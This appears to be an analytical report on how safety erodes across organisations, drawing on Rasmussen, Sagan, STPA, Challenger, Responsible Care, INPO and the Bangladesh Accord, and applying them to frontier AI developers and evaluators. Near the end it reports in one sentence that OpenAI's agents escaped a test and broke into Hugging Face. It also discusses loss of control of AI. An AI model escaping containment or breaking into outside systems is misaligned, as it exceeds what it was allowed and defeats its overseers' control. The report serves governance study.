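Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain why organisations approach the limit of safety. People usually have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits: the company must stay in business, the workload must be bearable, and the work must be safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working. Both pressures move people away from the first two limits and toward the third. People feel the first two limits every day but may not discover the third until they cross it.

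Extra layers of protection can hide this movement, because dropping one of several layers usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen concluded that such layers are likely to decay when cost pressure dominates. How far one party can safely go then depends on which protections others have already dropped, and it may have no way of finding out.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had each made the ship less stable. The company had also moved it to a route where the berth required a different docking procedure, and its crew worked under time pressure. People in different departments and companies had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could easily have seen the combined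 effect. Rasmussen took the same view of three other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. He thought removing the final error would only have delayed such an accident until another error triggered it.

This last claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe the accident that would have happened later. Cost pressure is also so common that an investigator can find it before almost any accident. Rasmussen's account is more useful for understanding the Zeebrugge decisions themselves, because it shows how each decision changed the risk created by the others.

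#### When competition weakens the checkers

Rasmussen also studied a group of tanker and ferry accidents and found that outside checks on shipowners had weakened, a problem that AI evaluators might recognise. These checks included insurers, national administrations and classification societies, which are private bodies that certify ships. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, and neither group kept legislators properly informed.

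When checkers compete for clients, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. If third-party evaluators compete for contracts with AI developers, the same pressure could weaken all of them, and a developer that hired a second evaluator would gain less than it expected. If developers and evaluators become less strict together, comparing one with the other would not reveal the change.

#### AcciMaps

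To trace such connections, Rasmussen and a colleague developed the AcciMap, a diagram that places each contribution to an accident at one of several levels. Government policy is at the top, followed by regulators, local government, company planning, the people and physical processes involved, and the equipment and surroundings. Arrows link each decision or event to what it affected.

One of their maps covers a truck that spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The lower levels show snow, a narrow road, another truck in the way and a driver going too fast. The truck went into a ditch, where a boulder broke its tank. The higher levels link the state of the road to a maintenance budget, the driver's schedule to competition between transport companies, and the weak tank to design rules and the supplier's habits. An inquiry that stopped at the driver's speed would have missed other causes,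 such as the weak tank, that could be fixed to make the next spill less harmful.

An AcciMap does not measure how much each factor contributed, and the analyst decides which arrows to draw, so a determined analyst can trace almost any accident to a government budget. The map is probably best for finding organisations that investigators have forgotten to question.

Rasmussen was sceptical of wider safety margins and safety campaigns, two common remedies for drift. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room, as drivers may do with anti-lock brakes. A safety campaign works only while it continues. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it. The experiments on uncertain thresholds support making the limit visible, but AI developers do not yet know where their limit is.

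### When extra safeguards backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) examined a proposal to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. He warned that additional guards could make a facility less secure in three ways.

The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats the whole system. This resembles the shared cause in the beta-factor model, except that here the extra safeguard can introduce the fault. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* describes Sagan's example of an aircraft with two extra engines. The extra engines make the plane less likely to lose all power but more likely to have an engine explode and bring it down. Similarly, each guard added to a security force might be working for the attackers. If that chance is 1% per guard, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including an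 infiltrator, and a force of twenty about 18%.

The second is social shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. An AI developer might release a more dangerous model because three evaluators had tested it instead of one.

#### How much shirking would it take?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but showed how much depends on the size of the effect. In Sagan's numerical example, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the starting figure but tried milder rules, in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the whole force is effective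 with these probabilities:

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, adding a third guard slightly reduces security, and a force of six is useless. Under the mildest rule, each added guard increases security, which soon becomes almost perfect. Bunn considered the milder rules more plausible because experienced people protect many real sites with large forces. He also suggested that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, so effort could rise with the number of guards. But he had no data on which rule was right.

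Later theoretical work has not settled the question. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, finds that free-riding can, but does not always, make a system with more backups less reliable.

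Bunn argues that the risk from infiltrators depends on what one of them can do. A single traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. Using several AI evaluators would likewise make it harder for one careless evaluator to get a dangerous model approved. But if each evaluator keeps a copy of the model, every additional copy increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs to break into only one evaluator.

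Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already stage to measure the effect of numbers. AI developers could run a similar test by giving evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous capability. If evaluators found it less often when they knew others were also looking, that would be direct evidence of shirking.

### Accidents as failures of control

Counting safeguards also misses accidents in which every safeguard works as intended. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly to deal with these accidents, and used it to analyse the Black Hawk shootdown. STAMP treats safety as something that people and machines must continually control. A controller, such as a manager or a computer program, gives instructions to whatever it controls and receives reports back. It decides what to do using a process model, which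 is its picture of the current situation. An accident can happen because an instruction was wrong or late, a report never arrived, or the process model was out of date.

STAMP has its own method for finding hazards in advance, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, with the instructions and reports that each one carries.
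3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these mistakes.

#### A constructed example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B use the same evaluator, and a government body can ask either of them to delay a release. The loss to prevent is a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. Developer A's arrangements have four control loops:

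| Controller | What it controls | Instructions | Reports back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Its model | Train, restrict, release or withdraw | Its own tests and records of use |
| Developer A | The evaluator's work for it | Test this version for hacking skill | The evaluator's findings |
| Evaluator | The test | Start, change or stop | Scores and logs |
| Government body | A's release | Please delay | A's summary of the findings |

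Developer B has the same four loops, with the same evaluator and government body.

The evaluator tests A's model and finds that it scores below A's danger threshold. A sends a summary to the government body, which sees no reason for delay. A then gives the model a tool for searching large codebases and releases the model. The contract covered one test of one version, so nobody tests the model again.

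A month later the evaluator tests B's model with and without a similar tool and finds that the tool doubles the score. A's model may therefore be far above its threshold, but the evaluator's contract with B bars it from telling A. B decides not to add the tool and truthfully tells the government body that its model is below the threshold.

The missing report is the evaluator's discovery about the tool, which no loop carries to A or the government body. The missing instruction is an order to retest every model that has gained such a tool. The government body can ask for a delay, but it has no loop to the evaluator, and its process model wrongly lists A's released model as having passed. Every party has kept its promises, but none is responsible for the retest.

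Two changes would close the gap. Contracts could allow the evaluator to report discoveries about its tests to the government body without naming the client, and developers could agree in advance to a retest whenever the body asks. Both are needed. If the body could not require a retest, a report could have as little effect as Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island, which was correct but led to no changes in the control rooms.

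STPA's third step also applies to the request for delay. The body might never make the request, make it when the model is safe, make it after the release, or withdraw it before the retest is complete. The last possibility is easy to overlook in an agreement that covers only how a delay begins.

Such a diagram does not show how likely the failure is or why a party might refuse an instruction. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the same theory to list ways people could lose control of AI systems. They study a simple arrangement with one controller and say that their work does not fully address systems without a single controller. AI developers as a group have no single controller. The government body in the example can only make requests, so if a developer refused, the control loop would still appear in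 the diagram but would not work in practice.

#### STPA inside one developer

Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to one company's internal use of an AI agent it did not fully trust, and found possible causes of harm ranging from software bugs to staff who delay a shutdown under competitive pressure.

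The analysis makes a reasonable case for trying STPA but does not compare it with other methods, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have identified the same causes. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, if fixed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, and service outages are much better understood than catastrophes caused by AI.

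Mylius drew the system boundary around one company, which excludes most of the factors that matter for joint failure, but suggests a wider version that would include regulators, incident-reporting centres and companies that supply computing power. Developers could agree on common terms and system boundaries through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This would make the method less work to apply and analyses easier to compare. But if the common template omitted a control loop, every developer that used it would probably overlook the same hazard.

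### Normalization of deviance

An analyst using STAMP can show that a controller misunderstands the situation. In her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to hold such mistaken beliefs. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because they feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

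Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing terrible happens. She found that the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. If she was right, stiffer punishment for knowingly taking risks would have made little difference.

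Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms from earlier research, illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX, and look for them in AI companies:

| Mechanism | Earlier case | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | *Challenger*'s launch had already slipped several times | People who want to delay a model must overcome those who want speed |
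| False assurance from past success | Shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which an organisation's own divisions block information | Knowledge of faults at Three Mile Island did not reach people who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who approve releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

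The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Faulty sensor data then led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had trusted Boeing for decades, and its managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. These small, separately approved steps fit the idea of normalization of deviance well.

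Three Mile Island is a weaker example of people gradually departing from a good standard. Barkett and colleagues stress the informal workarounds that had become routine at the plant. But the operators who cut back the emergency pumps were following their training, and the standard they had been taught was wrong. A developer that followed a badly designed safety framework exactly would resemble those operators more than the *Challenger* managers.

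A 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues, cited by Barkett and colleagues, also found signs of normalization in every sector it covered, drawing on 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA. But the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalization, so it was likely to find the phenomenon and could not measure how common it is.

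The evidence on AI developers themselves is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite departures of safety researchers and changes to safety frameworks, but they acknowledge that a company learning from experience might produce the same signs. They propose checking what prompts a company to change its rules, which should be new safety information if it is learning and a competitor's moves if it is drifting. The test is promising, but one event can fit both explanations. A rival's release, for example, might increase the pressure on a developer and also teach it something true about the risk.

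Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### From one organisation to several

The four mechanisms operate mostly inside one organisation, or between a company and its regulator. NASA's engineers shared managers, records and a launch schedule. Rival AI developers do not share these, so drift at one developer is not enough reason by itself to expect drift at the others. They could even drift in different directions and notice each other's mistakes.

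The missing argument must explain how one company's sense of what is normal spreads to another. Barkett and colleagues explain part of this by noting that a new technology has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. A developer judging whether its testing is adequate will probably compare it with its rivals' testing, so each company's cuts to testing can lower the standard for the next.

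Developers can also draw false assurance from one another's safety records. Suppose five developers have each released ten models without a disaster. A developer that looks only at its own record should not be very confident, because even with a 26% risk of disaster per release, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of ten safe releases in a row. If it counts all fifty releases, the risk per release that gives the same chance is only about 6%. But the releases can be pooled this way only if they are alike. Newer models can do more, and rivals may have had safeguards that this developer lacks or near misses they did not disclose. Every developer could therefore become more confident than the evidence justifies.

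Other forces work against joint drift. Rivals have a commercial reason to criticise one another's safety, and employees who move between companies can bring stricter habits as well as looser ones. It is therefore unclear whether several developers drift together more than divisions of one company do. Researchers could investigate this by studying when developers drop safeguards. If developers usually drop a safeguard soon after a rival does, and rarely while rivals keep it, that would support joint erosion or a cascade. If the timing is unrelated, each company may only be drifting on its own.

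### Cases chosen because they failed

Nearly all the accident research described here, like official inquiries, starts from disasters, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature the disasters share helped cause them. If 90% of all large organisations drift, three disasters picked at random would all involve drift about 73% of the time, even if drift had nothing to do with causing them. If only 20% drift, this coincidence would occur less than 1% of the time, and finding drift in all three would be strong evidence that it played a role. Three case studies of disasters cannot show how common drift is among large organisations.

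Barkett and colleagues answer that they chose their cases for the quality of the records. A study of normalization needs detailed internal documents, which organisations that have not failed rarely release. They also say that the cases establish how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. This is a fair defence of their claim about how drift works, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to give its safety staff the power to stop a release, because the value of that power depends on how often drift would otherwise cause serious harm.

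The Berkeley research avoids the problem by studying organisations that had not failed, but some organisations chosen for their good records will only have been lucky. A fairer comparison would start with a group of similar organisations before anyone knew which would fail, and record the same practices in all of them. This would be easy to begin with frontier AI developers because there are so few of them, but for the same reason it could take many years to learn anything about rare disasters. Studying near misses, which are more common, would give earlier results, provided that careful companies were not the only ones to report them.

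## Industry-wide safety schemes outside AI

In some industries, competitors set up a common safety programme that some companies joined and others did not, which allows a fairer comparison than studies of disasters do. The chemical industry's programme is the best studied. Similar schemes in nuclear power and clothing had much stronger ways of dealing with members that broke their promises, but there is less evidence about their effects.

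### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes this shared reputation as a commons, which any one company can damage for all the others.

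The comparison with a fishery is imperfect because overfishing hurts fishermen whatever the public thinks, while pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation. The companies' trade association could therefore protect them by improving public opinion instead of their conduct. According to Nash, trade associations have written environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

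The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a factory or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. When King and Lenox wrote about the program, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, since it often restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

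#### Members against non-members

US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

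Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was only about a ninth of a standard deviation in the yearly change. The pattern was similar for total emissions. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2.

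When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That version of the analysis relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but cautious about concluding that membership had slowed it.

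The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member of Responsible Care that looked only at its own falling emissions could easily have credited the program.

#### How self-selection misleads

Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. Suppose the companies that join have old plants that are hard to clean up. They would cut pollution by 2% a year without the programme and cut it by 4% with it. Non-members, with newer plants, cut theirs by 6%. In a simple comparison, members do two percentage points worse than non-members, even though the programme doubled their annual reduction. If the companies that join were instead about to modernise anyway, the same comparison would make the programme look more effective than it was.

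*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It used instrumental variables, which here are influences on membership that should have no direct effect on a given plant's pollution. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method relies on such differences in membership, and it can go wrong if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

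By this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset almost four years of that decline. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution per employee and, in several of its analyses, a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

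King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental programme could increase pollution because a common label can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can no longer easily tell good companies from bad ones, so they put less pressure on the bad ones, which then make less effort. If so, a joint pledge could weaken an outside check on every member at once. However, neither study observed this process inside companies.

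#### A different result for accidents

In a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable conclusion. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for self-selection, the researchers estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 members' plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

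The study's instrument for membership was the share of a company's toxic pollution made up of specially regulated air pollutants. A company that had to cut these pollutants anyway would find it cheaper to join. The method assumes that this share is connected with accidents only through membership, which is plausible but hard to verify.

Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents, but the estimate of 69% is hard to believe and deserves little weight. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. For accidents linked to chemical processes or to the programme's own codes, the implied rate is 6.70, which cannot be right because these accidents are a subset of the total and can't have a higher rate. Both results are also significant only at the 10% level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran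 instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what each costs a company. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and liability costs, and much of it requires only more attention from managers. A chief executive who must sign a safety report and face other executives at regional meetings may well provide that attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and saves a company little when the chemicals are unregulated. A pledge without penalties may therefore work best where it draws companies' attention to something already in their interest. A frontier developer has such an interest in protecting its models against theft, but not in delaying a profitable release.

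#### What outside certification added

The association began trying reviews by industry peers in 1996. In 1998, campaigners asked plants for information that the programme required them to share, and only 25% of the plants were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent third party.

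Researchers have found little sign that third-party certification worked, though it seemed a promising remedy. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit.

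This may be because the certifiers examined members' management practices, while the auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured emissions. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer has a testing procedure may likewise learn little about whether its models are safe.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's founding to a recommendation by the president's commission on the accident. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the companies incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report, so they were not simply following its recommendation.

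Nuclear operators had an unusually strong motive to cooperate on safety. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that one more accident could have led the country to close every nuclear plant, because there were other ways to generate electricity. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

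INPO influences its members in four main ways:

- **Peer inspection.** Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant. Slides published by CSIS describe these visits as "intrusive" and focused on how well the plant performs. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides.
- **Pressure on chief executives.** INPO briefs them on its findings about their plants. At an annual conference, they also learn how their plants rate against everyone else's.
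- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.
- **A regulator in reserve.** The NRC can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

INPO could find a problem and still not get it fixed quickly. In December 1984 its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and called the problems longstanding. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the plant's controls in 1985.

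#### How much credit INPO deserves

Rees considered INPO highly successful. Taylor and Wolak call it "a major factor" in the industry's safety gains. They note that the United States had no major nuclear accident in the decades after Three Mile Island, and that plants went from producing less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. But output is only an indirect sign of safety, and it began rising before INPO existed.

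Devanney believes that INPO brought the worst plants closer to the best and that it is far more effective than the NRC. But he attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. Taylor and Wolak's account makes that explanation less plausible, because nuclear plants are so cheap to run that their owners nearly always run them when they can.

The effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on safety is hard to isolate, mainly because every American nuclear company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. According to the National Academies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also considering stricter rules on plants' management and organisation in the early 1980s, just as the industry was setting up its own bodies. Companies may have improved because of INPO, because they feared those rules, or because Three Mile Island had frightened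 them. INPO's inspections and rankings plausibly account for a substantial part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

Even supporters of self-regulation do not treat it as a replacement for government regulation. Ellis, a former head of INPO, called it "not perfect and not sufficient". The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the nuclear industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC was not doing its job either. If so, the NRC was a weaker backstop than Rees's account suggests.

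INPO also creates a risk of common-cause failure. If its standards overlook a hazard, inspectors may miss it at every plant in the country.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered their staff back to work. Private auditors had inspected at least two of the factories inside under a scheme that Western clothing companies used. The auditors checked working conditions but did not check whether the building was structurally sound.

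Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Most unusually, the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought cases against two brands, and both settled, one for more than $2 million.

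By the end of the decade, factories had fixed roughly nine-tenths of the hazards found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count. That count does not measure how many lives the repairs saved. Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza were rare before 2013, so their absence since then is weak evidence that the Accord prevented any. Other programmes, including one run by North American companies, were inspecting factories at the same time.

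The economist Laura Boudreau worked with that North American group on a randomised trial in 84 factories, published in 2024. The companies enforced a legal requirement for worker-manager safety committees in some factories before others. Enforcement improved compliance and had small positive effects on safety measures. The trial supports the idea that large customers can make their suppliers follow safety rules, though it did not test the Accord.

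### Which conditions AI developers meet

The White House Accord differs from all three schemes in important ways:

| Scheme | Penalty for a lapse | Who inspects | Members | Does one accident hurt all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Expulsion, never used | Each company, later also peers | About 180 companies | Yes, through reputation |
| INPO | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible closure by the NRC | INPO staff and peers | 26, every US nuclear utility | Yes, perhaps fatally |
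| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Independent engineers | Over 200 brands | Partly, through reputation |
| White House Accord | None stated | An auditor each company picks | Six companies | Unclear |

AI developers have the advantage of being few. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and they would easily notice a laggard if they saw one another's audit results. But the White House Accord does not require companies to share those results. It also leaves out some capable developers, including all the Chinese ones, whereas every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO.

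It is much less clear that a disaster at one AI developer would hurt the others. It could bring strict rules for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals. Taylor and Wolak compare nuclear power with finance and argue that banks had less reason than nuclear companies to restrain one another, because people regard finance as too important to shut down. Regulators also limited what a nuclear company could earn, so taking risks brought it little extra profit. AI developers seem closer to banks on both points, since their customers are coming to depend on them and the rewards for getting ahead are very large.

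The largest gap is in enforcement. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that effective schemes have outside coercion and impartial checks on compliance. In the United States, no regulator licenses frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so an industry inspectorate would have no comparable regulator to call on. Outsiders also lack the data to test whether such a scheme works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no equivalent record of safeguard failures.

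Insurers could ask for safety ratings before covering a developer, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. Developers could also copy the Bangladesh Accord by signing a contract that would let an outside party, such as a group of large customers, take them to arbitration. Competition law might be less of an obstacle to this than to penalties that rivals impose on one another, because the outside party would not be a competitor.

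## Audits of AI developers' commitments and of the clauses that loosen them

Without public records of how well AI developers' safeguards work, outsiders have to judge whether the companies keep their promises mostly from the companies' own documents.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. A company met an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

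| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was a little over half. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its low score.

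Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people assigning points at random, at the study's average rate, would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a lot of judgement. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points, and means very little, but the difference between either of them and Apple is far too large to be due to scoring disagreements.

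Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. On average they met about 17% of the indicators, and eleven companies met none. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies met none of the three indicators and the rest met at most two. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

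The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, so many of them passed because they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. As with Responsible Care, the companies that joined may have differed from the others from the start. Membership also earned most of them a point, because it counted as evidence of sharing information about risks, but one point explains only a tenth of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the pledge suits companies that build advanced models. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask a company that largely doesn't develop models to strictly protect model weights.

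### What a disclosure score can miss

A company can keep a promise without writing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the signatories promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models. If it has an excellent programme for catching dishonest employees but never mentions the programme, it scores zero on that indicator.

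A company can also publish a strict policy, ignore it and still get the point. This scoring error is more dangerous because a good score gives nobody a reason to look further. Even an obvious contradiction may not lower a company's score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the pledge was too vague to support a stricter standard.

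A score based on a pledge also omits anything the pledge doesn't cover. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can contain its own models during testing. OpenAI ranked first, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The scores are even less informative about joint failure. All sixteen companies met the indicator for taking part in an information-sharing forum, and all did so through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government, both through agreements with the institute itself. Though scored separately, all eighteen successes depended on one government body, which has since changed its name twice and stopped publishing its assessments.

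Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report their actions perhaps six months after signing. Fewer companies would then score zero only because they said nothing. These changes would do less about companies that describe safeguards they do not use, unless outsiders could check the reports.

### OpenAI's conditional clause

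OpenAI said in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Critics objected to this clause, among other parts of the update, according to Fortune (2025).

The clause depends on a release. A rival that used a dangerous model carelessly inside its own company would not trigger it, however great the risk. OpenAI also set four conditions on any adjustment, each of which leaves something open:

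| What OpenAI says it would do | What remains open |
|---|---|
| "Rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed | How OpenAI would learn what safeguards a rival has |
| Publicly acknowledge the adjustment | Whether other developers would treat it as permission |
| Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | How much is "meaningful", and whether anyone adds up several small increases |
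| Keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" | More protective than what, though presumably it means than the rival's |

Confirming what a rival does could be difficult. If eleven of sixteen companies publish nothing that shows how they protect their models, a developer could easily mistake a rival's undisclosed safeguards for weak ones. It might then loosen its own in response.

The condition about overall risk could permit a large increase if several developers apply it separately, even though it sounds strict. Suppose one company's reckless release creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Four others then relax their safeguards, and each adds an independent 1% chance, which it considers too small to matter. The total risk rises to about 13.5%, more than a third higher than before. This would be joint erosion even if all four companies had assessed their risks honestly.

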